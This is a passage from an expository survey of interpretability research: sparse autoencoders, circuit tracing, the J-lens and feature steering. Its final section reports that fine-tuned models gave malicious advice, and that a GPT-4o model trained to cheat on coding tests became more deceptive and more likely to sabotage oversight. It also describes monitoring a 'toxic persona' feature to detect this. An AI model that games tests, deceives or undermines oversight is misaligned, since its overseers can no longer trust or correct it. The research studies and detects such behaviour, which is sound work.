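Explained variance has a different weakness, which *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examined in ten language models. Many models produce massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. The models use them to direct attention, but they depend little on the text's content. Because of their size, a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models.

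Let *w* be that direction's share of the variance. The unexplained share then splits into two parts:

total unexplained = *w* × (unexplained along the direction) + (1 − *w*) × (unexplained elsewhere)

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly. In Qwen-2.5-7B, all other directions together made up about 0.11% of the variance. The SAE failed to reconstruct 33% of that 0.11%, but this was only 0.04% of the total variance, so its explained variance was 99.96%.

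Across the models Delisle and Tan tested, SAEs with 64 active features missed between 12 and 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. These were small dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens, so better ones probably miss less. For dictionaries that others had published, they compared the unexplained share outside the direction with the overall unexplained share:

| Published dictionaries | Unexplained outside the direction ÷ unexplained overall (median) |
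|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, OpenAI's for GPT-2 | 1.02 to 1.05 |
| Pythia | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen Scope | 98.8 |

A Gemma Scope 2 dictionary that explains 90% of the variance overall would thus typically explain about 79% of the variance that isn't along the dominant direction. The Qwen Scope ratio is misleadingly high because its developers excluded extreme activations from training. When Delisle and Tan excluded about 0.8% of activations from the test as well, the ratio fell to about 1.03. OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries have a low ratio because they rescale each activation before encoding it. In the original units, the ratio for one of them was 10.9.

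On tokens with massive activations, an ordinary SAE used about 63 of its 64 active features to represent the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan subtract this direction, train the SAE on what remains, and add the direction back afterwards. The resulting SAEs did up to 44% less damage to the model's predictions.

Another remedy, whitening, rescales activations so that they vary about equally in every direction. It reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 39% but made the total error 2.4 times as large, so it would have been rejected if judged only by explained variance.

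### The structure of the error

The activation partly predicts the errors of published dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, which it would not do if the errors were random. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted a linear map that predicts the error, *x* − x̂, from the activation *x*. The map explained 15 to 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the dictionary. A linear probe also predicted 70 to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length.

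A missing feature would produce this kind of error. If the dictionary has no entry for a unit direction *c*, and *c* is perpendicular to everything else in the activation, the error is (*x*·*c*)*c*, which is linear in *x*. A feature that is in the dictionary but switches on only above a strength of 0.4 produces a nonlinear error. The error is 0 when the concept is absent, 0.3 when its strength is 0.3, and 0 again when its strength is 2.

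In the middle layers of the Gemma models, larger dictionaries had less linear error, as expected if they learn some of the missing features. The remaining, nonlinear error stayed about the same even when dictionaries with the same number of active features differed greatly in size. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew.

Thresholds and other encoder mistakes explain little of the nonlinear error. When Engels and colleagues kept each dictionary's directions but used a stronger algorithm to find the strengths, the total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part barely changed. They also trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were slightly less interpretable. The difference is small but suggests that the nonlinear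 part contains fewer ordinary features that a larger dictionary could learn. It might instead contain concepts that aren't single directions, or structure too dense for a sparse sum.

The nonlinear part of the error still affects the model's performance. Adding either part back to the reconstruction restored some of the lost performance, roughly in proportion to that part's size.

This structure also helps explain why Gurnee (2024) found that SAE reconstructions raised the model's loss more than random points at the same distance from the original activation did. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random error lies mostly in directions that later layers barely respond to. For example, if later layers respond to only 200 of 2,000 dimensions, a random error has on average 10% of its squared length in those 200. An SAE's error comes from real activations, so a much larger share of it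 can lie in those dimensions.

Engels and colleagues cite two follow-up studies that support this explanation. In both, the gap disappeared when the random errors pointed along the difference between two real activations. SAE errors therefore seem to do about as much harm as other realistic changes of the same size, while ordinary random noise seems to do unusually little.

### Larger dictionaries and rare concepts

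A larger dictionary reconstructs activations better, but the returns diminish quickly. For a dictionary of *n* features with *k* active, Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to the unexplained share of variance in GPT-4's activations:

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln *k* − 0.017 ln *n* − 0.042 ln *k* ln *n*) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second doesn't depend on *n*. The formula gives these values:

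| Active features | 131,000 in the dictionary | 16.8 million | Limit as *n* grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Making the dictionary 128 times as large thus removes less than a third of the unexplained variance. The limit is extrapolated and can't be literally true, since an unlimited dictionary could contain every activation. Gao and colleagues suggest that it might reflect noise or some other structure in the activations that SAEs can't capture efficiently. The constant nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues found in Gemma fits this idea.

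Error also fell slowly as dictionaries grew for SAEs trained on text embeddings. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that the error was proportional to the dictionary size *n* raised to a power between −0.12 and −0.18. Halving the error would take a dictionary roughly 50 to 300 times as large.

These averages barely reflect rare concepts. Suppose a concept occurs on one token in a million and accounts for a tenth of the activation's variance there. Adding a perfect feature for it would raise the overall explained variance by about 0.00001 of a percentage point. Training therefore puts almost no pressure on the dictionary to learn such a feature, and neither explained variance nor loss recovered would show that it was missing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the poor recovery of rare features in their artificial data to this bias toward frequent ones.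 Engels and colleagues also cite Templeton and colleagues, who found that how often a city or chemical element occurred predicted whether the dictionary had a feature for it.

Errors are also concentrated on particular tokens. Engels and colleagues found that small and large dictionaries reconstructed largely the same tokens badly. Someone who needs a rare concept may do better with a dictionary trained on relevant text than with a larger general one. The specialised dictionaries in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) explained about 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's at every level of sparsity tested and recovered more of the loss.

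### Completeness in classifiers

Research on image and text classifiers asks a related question: how well could someone predict the classifier's output from the concept scores alone? This property is called completeness, an idea that goes back to work by Yeh and colleagues in 2020. A framework from September 2026 relates it to reconstruction error. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, split the classifier into a part *h* that produces the activation and a part *g* that turns it into the output. They then define three errors, each a root mean square over a set of inputs:

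- Reconstruction error is the distance between the activation and its reconstruction from the concepts.
- Fidelity error is the difference between the classifier's output and what *g* produces from the reconstruction.
- Completeness error is the smallest error that any allowed function could achieve when predicting the output from the concept scores.

They prove that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ *K* × reconstruction error

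where *K* is the most that *g* can magnify a change in the activation. The first inequality holds because decoding the concepts and applying *g* is one of the allowed functions.

For a logit with weights (0.5, −0.2), *K* is about 0.54, so a reconstruction error of length 1 can change the logit by at most 0.54. An error of (0.2, 0.5) doesn't change it at all, because 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0. A good reconstruction therefore guarantees a good prediction if *K* is small, but a bad reconstruction may also predict well. If many nonlinear layers follow the activation, *K* can be too large for this guarantee to be useful.

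Completeness can also be perfect when fidelity is poor. If a decoder returned every activation at half its proper size, *g* would receive the wrong input, but another function could double the scores and recover the output exactly. High completeness means that the scores contain enough information to recover the output, but the classifier may not use the concepts, and people may not be able to understand them. Poché and colleagues' comparison of factorisation methods also suggests that good results on such measures don't guarantee useful explanations.

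Kůr and colleagues also ask when the contributions of separate concepts add up to the prediction. The contributions add up to the reconstructed model's prediction if everything after the concept scores is linear, as it can be at a classifier's last layer. Otherwise they may not. Suppose two concepts have scores *a* and *b*, the output is max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), and both scores are 1, so the output is 1. Removing either concept lowers the output to 0, so each contributes 1 and the total is 2. If contributions are measured instead by starting with neither concept and adding one alone, the output stays at 0 each time, so the total is 0.

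### Whether these scores predict usefulness

Researchers usually compare SAE designs by how well they reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, also measures how useful the features are for tasks such as detecting a concept or separating it from related ones. It found that better reconstruction at the same sparsity did not necessarily make a dictionary more useful. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than other designs but were far better at separating concepts.

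Reconstruction also failed to predict usefulness in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026), which compared six SAEs at one point in Gemma-3 1B. The paper tested whether the effects of changing single features add up to the effect of changing several together. A score for how badly they add up correlated with errors about the sign of the combined effect at 0.27 to 0.43. Unexplained variance, which measures reconstruction error, correlated with those sign errors at only −0.11 to −0.01.

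Reconstruction may be a better guide among dictionaries of the same design. Gao and colleagues found that larger dictionaries, which reconstruct better, generally did better on the study's other tests, including one for 61 known concepts. Increasing the number of active features made it easier to find features for known concepts, but harder to describe features by simple patterns of tokens.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the usefulness tests in SAEBench and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. One, Spurious Correlation Removal, trains a biased classifier, for example on data in which all the doctors are men. It then ablates the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. The other, Targeted Probe Perturbation, ablates the features most important for recognising one class and checks whether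 this harms recognition of that class more than of others. When the tests ablated 500 features, both scores got worse as the SAE's training progressed.

The tests are also noisy. Chanin ran each one five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. With 50 features ablated, Targeted Probe Perturbation gave an average score of 0.094, and the scores of two single runs would have to differ by at least 0.083 before the difference could be considered real. The most reliable test was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, for which a difference of 0.004 to 0.008 was enough.

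Chanin also compared four variants of the Matryoshka design. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished them, and 4 of those 7 measured reconstruction or sparsity. When the SAEs differed more, the tests gave reasonably similar rankings. Large differences between designs on SAEBench are therefore believable if they don't depend on the two faulty tests, but small ones often reflect the random seed.

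Coverage matters less for steering with a feature than for removing a concept, because researchers usually add the reconstruction error back when they steer. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that SAEs with many active features could steer about as well as sparser ones. Adding the error back helps less when removing a concept, because any part of the concept that the dictionary missed stays in the activation.

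### From one layer to the whole computation

Coverage figures usually describe a single layer. The experimenter replaces that layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and runs the other layers as before. If the loss hardly rises, the features at that point contain nearly everything the later layers need to predict typical text. That is a strong result for a residual stream dictionary, because everything the earlier layers computed has to pass through the stream.

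The rise in loss when a dictionary's reconstruction replaces the original activations doesn't show how earlier layers computed the dictionary's features or how later layers use them. Rotating the axes of the activation space would give a perfect reconstruction with no rise in loss, but it would explain nothing. The figure is also an average over ordinary text, so it may not apply to the unusual input someone wants to explain.

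Figures for separate layers can't simply be combined. Suppose that replacing any one of 40 layers raises the loss by 0.05. If all the dictionaries miss the same information, replacing every layer might raise the loss by little more than 0.05. If they miss different information, the increase could be 2.0, or even higher if later layers amplify earlier errors. Measuring the combined effect requires replacing many layers at once.

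## Experiments that trace a computation through features

Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and a dictionary shows that features for Dallas, Texas and capital cities were active. At least two computations would fit these active features. The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Or it might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, in which case the Texas feature could be active without affecting the answer. To find out which computation the model used, researchers have to measure how strongly each feature affects later ones, then change a feature and check whether the later ones change as expected.

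The main obstacle to tracing a computation through features is the MLP in each layer. One could train an SAE on the MLP's input and another on its output, but thousands of nonlinear neurons lie between the two, so the effect of an input feature on the output depends on which other input features are active.

### Replacing the MLPs

A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP. It has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. Each feature detects something in the input and adds a fixed direction to the output, so the only nonlinear step is the one that activates the feature. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* combined transcoders with SAEs in GPT-2 Small, which made the paths through the MLPs and through the part of attention that moves information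 strictly linear.

With one transcoder per layer, a concept that stays active over ten layers can appear as ten nearly identical features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, instead uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the chains of features but makes the dictionary much larger. In an 18-layer model, features in the first layer need 18 sets of output directions, those in the second need 17, and so on, for a total of 171 sets instead of 18.

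Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model by substituting the cross-layer transcoder for every MLP. In their tests, its most probable next token matched the original model's only about half the time. This is a much harder test than the single-layer replacements described earlier, because errors in earlier layers change the inputs to later ones. The replacement model disagrees with the original too often to be trusted on its own to explain a given answer, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt.

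### From features to a graph

To make the correction, the researchers run the original model on the prompt and freeze its normalisation factors and its attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from each earlier one. They then add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's. The corrected model reproduces the original's activations exactly on that prompt, and its features affect one another linearly.

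Let feature *i* have strength *fᵢ* and output direction *dᵢ*, and let *eⱼ* be the vector that a later feature *j* uses to read the stream. At the same token position, the direct effect of *i* on *j* is then

*fᵢ* (*eⱼ* · *dᵢ*)

To move between positions, the signal also passes through attention heads. When the attention patterns are frozen, the heads only multiply the signal by fixed matrices. The table shows, with invented numbers, how a "Texas" feature might get its value.

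| Source | Strength | Inner product | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| "State" feature | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Error term | | | 0.3 |
| Bias | | | −0.4 |
| Total | | | 2.0 |

The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes such effects from every active feature, error term and input token to every other feature and output logit. The result is an attribution graph, which is far too large to read without pruning. One way to prune it is to convert the contributions to each node into shares, then multiply the shares along each path to measure influence. In the table, "Dallas" supplies two thirds of the input to "Texas", leaving out the bias. If "Texas" supplied half the input to the logit for "Austin", the influence of "Dallas" along this path would be one third. Pruning removes nodes with little total influence on the answer, and a person then groups the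 remaining features by what they seem to represent.

The error terms are what the transcoder failed to reproduce. The graph shows their effects on later nodes but not their causes, so a large error term shows that something influenced the answer without identifying it. The error terms also guarantee that the corrected model gives the same output as the original, so this match is not evidence that the graph is correct.

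The graph can also be wrong about the effects of larger changes. Removing "Dallas" in the example lowers the reading for "Texas" from 2.0 to 0.4. Removing "State" as well would give −0.1, which ReLU turns into zero. A large change might also switch on features that were inactive on this prompt and so don't appear in the graph. The graph is therefore a hypothesis, which researchers test by changing features in the original model.

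### A traced example and its limits

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper, and one of their examples was the Dallas prompt. The graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from there, together with features for capitals, to "Austin". It also contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to have used both of the suspected computations. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features instead, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that later layers use the state as an intermediate step, but it doesn't show how much of the original answer came from that step and how much from the direct path.

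Asking a model how it reached an answer can't replace these experiments. When Lindsey and colleagues had a model add numbers, the method it described had little to do with the one it used.

Few prompts give results as clear as the Dallas one. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the graphs themselves, so the method's success rate on ordinary text may differ. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the method, lists the one-in-four figure among the method's limits and adds that graphs are harder to read when a feature's role is to prevent an output. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) also says the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps. Researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic, have since published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia,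 which also hosts an interactive viewer for the graphs.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph doesn't show how the model computed them. It can show information moving from the word "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why an attention head attended to "Dallas" rather than "capital". This limitation matters most when the main task is finding the right position in the prompt, as when a model copies the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the same phrase.

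Features can help here too. A head scores each pair of positions with a product of two vectors, and each vector is a linear function of the stream at one position. If the stream is a sum of features at both positions, with strengths *fᵢ* and *gⱼ*, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ *fᵢ gⱼ* (*dᵢ*ᵀ*M dⱼ*)

where *M* is a fixed matrix for that head. A large term might show, for example, that the head looks from a position that needs a state to one that contains a Texan city. Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic published a method based on this idea in 2025. It produces a lot of terms, since 100 active features at each position make 10,000 pairs. The scores also compete, so a head can look away from "Dallas" merely because the score for another word has risen.

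### Editing a circuit to remove a bias

Sparse feature circuits, which Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024, leave the model's own components in place. They use SAEs to describe the activations and gradients to estimate how much each feature affects a chosen output *m*:

effect of feature *i* ≈ *fᵢ* × ∂*m*/∂*fᵢ*

The gradients also pass through attention, so nothing needs to be frozen, but the estimate is approximate. If *m* is max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), with *a* at 1 and *b* at 0.5, the formula gives *a* an effect of 1, but removing *a* lowers *m* by only 0.5 because *m* can't fall below zero.

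Marks and colleagues tested whether such a circuit was good enough to repair a classifier. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it learned to rely largely on gender. They then found the features that most affected its output, judged from examples which ones concerned gender, and ablated those. On data with both genders in both professions, accuracy rose from roughly 60% to nearly 90%, and retraining the classifier afterward raised it further.

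The result is practically interesting because the ablation needed no balanced training data. It is also better evidence than a plausible label, because the edit changed the classifier's errors as expected from the labels. But the model was small, there were only two professions, and gender is a cue that people easily recognise. SAEBench's Spurious Correlation Removal is an automated test based on this experiment. Chanin advised researchers to stop using that test, but his objection concerns its value for ranking dictionaries and doesn't undermine the original result.

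### Features for concepts and features for functions

An attribution graph describes one prompt, and a feature in it may do something different on another prompt. As described earlier, Hoang and colleagues found a contrast between factual features and copying features. That contrast rests on a distinction between features that carry a concept and features that serve a function, for which the prompt supplies the content.

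The experiment used four tasks to find function features in Gemma 2-2B: copying a word that had followed an earlier phrase, assigning labels to arbitrary trigger words, applying rules about invented things ("every storpist is a stopin"), and translating. Translation is a mixed case because it also requires vocabulary the model learned in training. A feature qualified if it was active on at least 90% of a task's examples and across nearly all its prompt templates. Only 4 to 78 of about 65,000 features qualified for each task and type of SAE.

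To find concept features, they trained a mask to select features that could change which country the model says a city is in without changing its answers about other facts about the city. The mask selected between 2,828 and 12,900 features, depending on the SAE, and none of them were among the function features.

The researchers next ablated each set of function features at the last position of the prompt, on examples the model had answered correctly. For comparison, they ablated equally large sets of other features with similar activity. The table shows four of the twelve combinations they tested.

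| Task and SAE | Features ablated | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after ablating similar features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, ReLU | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| Labels, TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Invented rules, Matryoshka | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1% |
| Translation, Matryoshka | 16 | 66.0% | 97.5% |

The chosen features did more damage than the controls in all twelve cases, so the model evidently relies on them. Of the 239 function features, 159 had individual effects on the logits that fitted none of the method's patterns, and 74 had diffuse effects. Only three pushed the logits in one consistent direction, and three more had effects confined to a few directions.

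Depending on the SAE, 14% to 36% of the concept features with enough data had effects that were at least roughly low-dimensional, but only 25 of these 10,632 features pushed the logits in one consistent direction.

The two groups differ partly because of how Hoang and colleagues chose them. They required function features to be active whatever the correct answer was, so ablating one was almost certain to affect different words on different prompts. For example, if ablating a copying feature always lowered the logit of the word to be copied, the effect would be consistent but would look scattered when logits were compared by word. The study also covers only one layer of one model, with at most 64 contexts per feature. It still shows that a feature can have a causal effect and a clear role without being a useful direction for steering.

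### The J-space

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the model's vocabulary instead of a learned dictionary. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. If *h*_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position *t*, they compute

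*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,t′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,t

over 1,000 prompts and over all positions *t*′ from *t* onwards. Each derivative is a matrix that gives the effect of a tiny change in the activation on a final vector. Multiplying the average by the model's output map gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The direction for "spider" is the one that, across many contexts, most directly favours saying "spider". Averaging removes effects that are specific to one prompt.

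There are more tokens than dimensions, so these directions could together span the whole activation space. The J-space contains only the activations that are sums of a few token directions, usually at most 25, with no negative strengths. In the example from the discussion of superposition, three directions 120 degrees apart together span the plane, but using one at a time reaches only three lines out from the centre.

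In Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 token directions were typically active at once in layers between roughly 38% and 92% of the way through the model. They accounted for at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explained. By that measure the J-space is a small part of the activation, but the variance a direction explains is a poor guide to how much later layers use it, as massive activations showed.

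Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on an intermediate concept that is never stated. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the answer that matched the new concept in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

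Swapping the intermediate word, such as "spider", took effect earlier than swapping the answer, such as "8", by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model finds the intermediate word and the answer in two separate steps. If swapping "spider" worked only because its direction already contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

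The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They found a direction for each intermediate concept by averaging activations, without using the J-lens, and split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. They then repeated the swap with each part on 90 questions.

| What they swapped | Share of the direction's variance | Answer followed the swap |
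|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the words | | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged direction | 10–15% | 61% |
| Remainder | 85–90% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 85–90% | 6% |

In the last row, which is the most informative, the remainder had some effect, but nearly all of that effect disappeared when the concept could not re-enter the J-space in later layers.

Other computations bypass the J-space. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model was processing a Spanish passage, it said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In a broader test, they ablated the ten most active token directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. The strongest version reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near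 zero but barely affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. The ablation harmed performance on school-level maths much less when the model could write out its working.

Gurnee and colleagues also switched off the 1% of attention heads in these layers that best copied J-space content from one position to another. In a test where they planted a concept in the prompt's activations and asked the model what it noticed, this reduced the share of correct reports from 54% to 9%. Switching off equally many random heads did not reduce it. In ordinary text, switching off the selected heads changed the model's top next-token prediction at only 5% of positions. The experiment identifies heads that carry the information, but doesn't explain why they attend to one position rather than another.

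The swaps often fail. When one country, month, animal or number replaced another across sixteen kinds of question, the right answer for the replacement ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't match the words for them. The lens also has no single direction for a concept that takes several tokens, such as "prompt injection".

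The paper's title refers to a theory of human consciousness in which many specialised processes share information through a small common workspace. Anthropic invited outside responses, published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's developers, see close parallels but point out that the brain sustains its workspace through feedback loops, which a transformer largely lacks within a single pass. Butlin and three co-authors consider the case for a workspace inconclusive, partly because nobody has shown that the model contains the separate modules that a workspace would connect.

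Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tested the technical claims rather than the analogy. He replicated the central ones on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and finds the evidence for a shared store of intermediate results compelling. However, he expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. Such errors matter more for interventions than for reading, because ablating an inexact direction leaves part of the concept behind and disturbs something else. On some of his Qwen prompts, swapping the intermediate word and swapping the answer worked about equally well, which weakens the timing argument for two separate steps there. He also points out that the J-lens finds a computation's variables but not its algorithm. For example, it can show that the model represents "spider" before it answers "8", but not how the later layers get from one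 to the other.

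## Case studies of steering and auditing in large models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers changed a feature to find out how a model reached a particular answer. Developers have also steered their own large models to change the models' general behaviour, and searched activations for the cause of misbehaviour. The evidence ranges from striking examples on a few prompts to effects measured over whole test sets.

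### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model in early 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

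One feature was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly active on other landmarks and bridges. It also responded to the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and to pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary's training data contained only text.

To test the feature's effect, the researchers fixed its strength at ten times the highest value they had seen. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the model then began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic put a steered version online for 24 hours in May 2024. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that this version recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10, and wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge when asked for a love story.

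Anthropic called the intervention "a precise, surgical change". The change to the activations was precise, but it affected behaviour broadly, and the bridge came up in replies to most questions. The feature was also set to ten times its usual maximum, a strength that later layers do not normally receive. The demonstration therefore shows that the direction can make the model talk about the bridge, but not what the feature does at ordinary strengths.

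A feature for errors in code was active on division by zero and on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers set the feature to three times its maximum activation on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they set it to minus five times its maximum on code with a bug, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. When they also added another input marker to the end of the prompt, the model rewrote the function correctly, though the researchers say this result is sensitive to the details of the prompt.

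Another feature was active on functions that add numbers. With this feature set to five times its maximum activation, the model was given a function that multiplies 1 by 2. It output 3, with an explanation that the function returns the sum.

These effects match the labels, even though the labels were based only on text that activates the features. But the researchers chose features that were easy to interpret and showed single examples rather than success rates. The negative strengths are also artificial, because ReLU never gives a feature a strength below zero.

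The same dictionaries contained features for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into these features, because a model can represent lying without lying.

### Social-bias features

Durmus and colleagues measured the effects of steering more systematically in Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). They steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, and tested its general and medical knowledge, its score on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, and its answers to multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

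The study tested steering strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, steering any of the 29 features reduced general-knowledge accuracy relatively little. Outside that range accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model sometimes became unusable. The study cites the earlier paper for its steering procedure, and that paper expresses strengths as multiples of a feature's maximum activation. If both use the same scale, the tenfold setting in the Golden Gate experiment was well outside the range of −5 to 5.

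The table shows how much the share of each kind of answer changed, in percentage points, as the strength rose from −5 to 5.

| Feature | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | +50 | +22 |
| Left-wing political ideologies | −47 | −25 |
| Political neutrality and independence | +18 | +24 |
| A feature specific to immigration | not reported | +4 |

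With one exception, the political features strongly shifted answers on their own topics in the expected direction. The immigration feature barely affected answers about immigration, and the anti-abortion feature changed those answers more than five times as much. The neutrality feature raised anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, an even split between the two options. A feature that pushes a model towards the middle can therefore look politically biased if the model started on one side.

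Bias scores were less predictable. Strengthening a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. Anthropic points out that the label doesn't show which way the feature pushes the output. A feature for discussions of bias could make the model bring gender into its answers more often, which would raise its bias score on BBQ.

The most useful feature was one for multiple perspectives and balance. At a strength of 5, it reduced the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7% without lowering accuracy on BBQ. The overall bias score fell by only about 3%. A feature for neutrality and impartiality also lowered bias scores in all nine categories, though it may have slightly reduced accuracy.

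The researchers estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples, so small differences are unreliable. They tested only 29 features out of millions. They also steered the model while it was processing the question as well as while it was answering, so some of the effects may come from the model reading the question differently. In a limited comparison, steering with prompts had about as many side effects as steering with features.

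### Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

Steering can also help explain unintended behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect with 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single field, such as health or law. A model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

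The researchers measured misalignment as the share of answers to 44 prompts that another language model judged to be malicious or to promote illegal or unethical acts. To look for the cause, they used a dictionary of 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o before its chat training. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation increased after fine-tuning. They then steered with each of the top 1,000 features, using only strengths at which at most 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

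The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it was active when a user tried to get around the model's restrictions by asking it to play a character. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers, and subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that the reduction was almost complete for the model trained on insecure code, but not for the one trained on bad legal information. OpenAI says adding a single vector can feel like a "blunt instrument", and steered answers were sometimes incoherent or ended abruptly.

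The increase in this feature's activation separated misaligned from aligned models without error. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had selected the feature partly for its increase in some of the same models. Its behaviour in other training runs is better evidence:

- When only 5% of the training data was bad, the feature's activation had already risen substantially, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code.
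- The feature was more active in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on coding tests. This model also scored zero on the main test, but other tests found that it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.
- The feature was not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written data. These models gave some misaligned answers too, but mostly when they had also become incoherent, so the cause was probably different.

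Monitoring the feature could therefore give early warning of problems that tests of the model's answers would miss. Wang and colleagues don't report how often it would give false alarms across many ordinary training runs.

The feature explains only part of the misbehaviour. Steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but not more false statements. Steering with a sarcasm feature did produce false statements. No single feature reproduced the mixture of faults in any of the fine-tuned models.

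Retraining was a simpler way to repair the models than steering. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment to almost zero. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving a misalignment score of 0.5%, but that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy audit. They already knew what the misbehaviour was and had prompts that produced it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. To see whether the prompts were necessary, they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, but an auditor would have had to recognise their importance without the steering tests.

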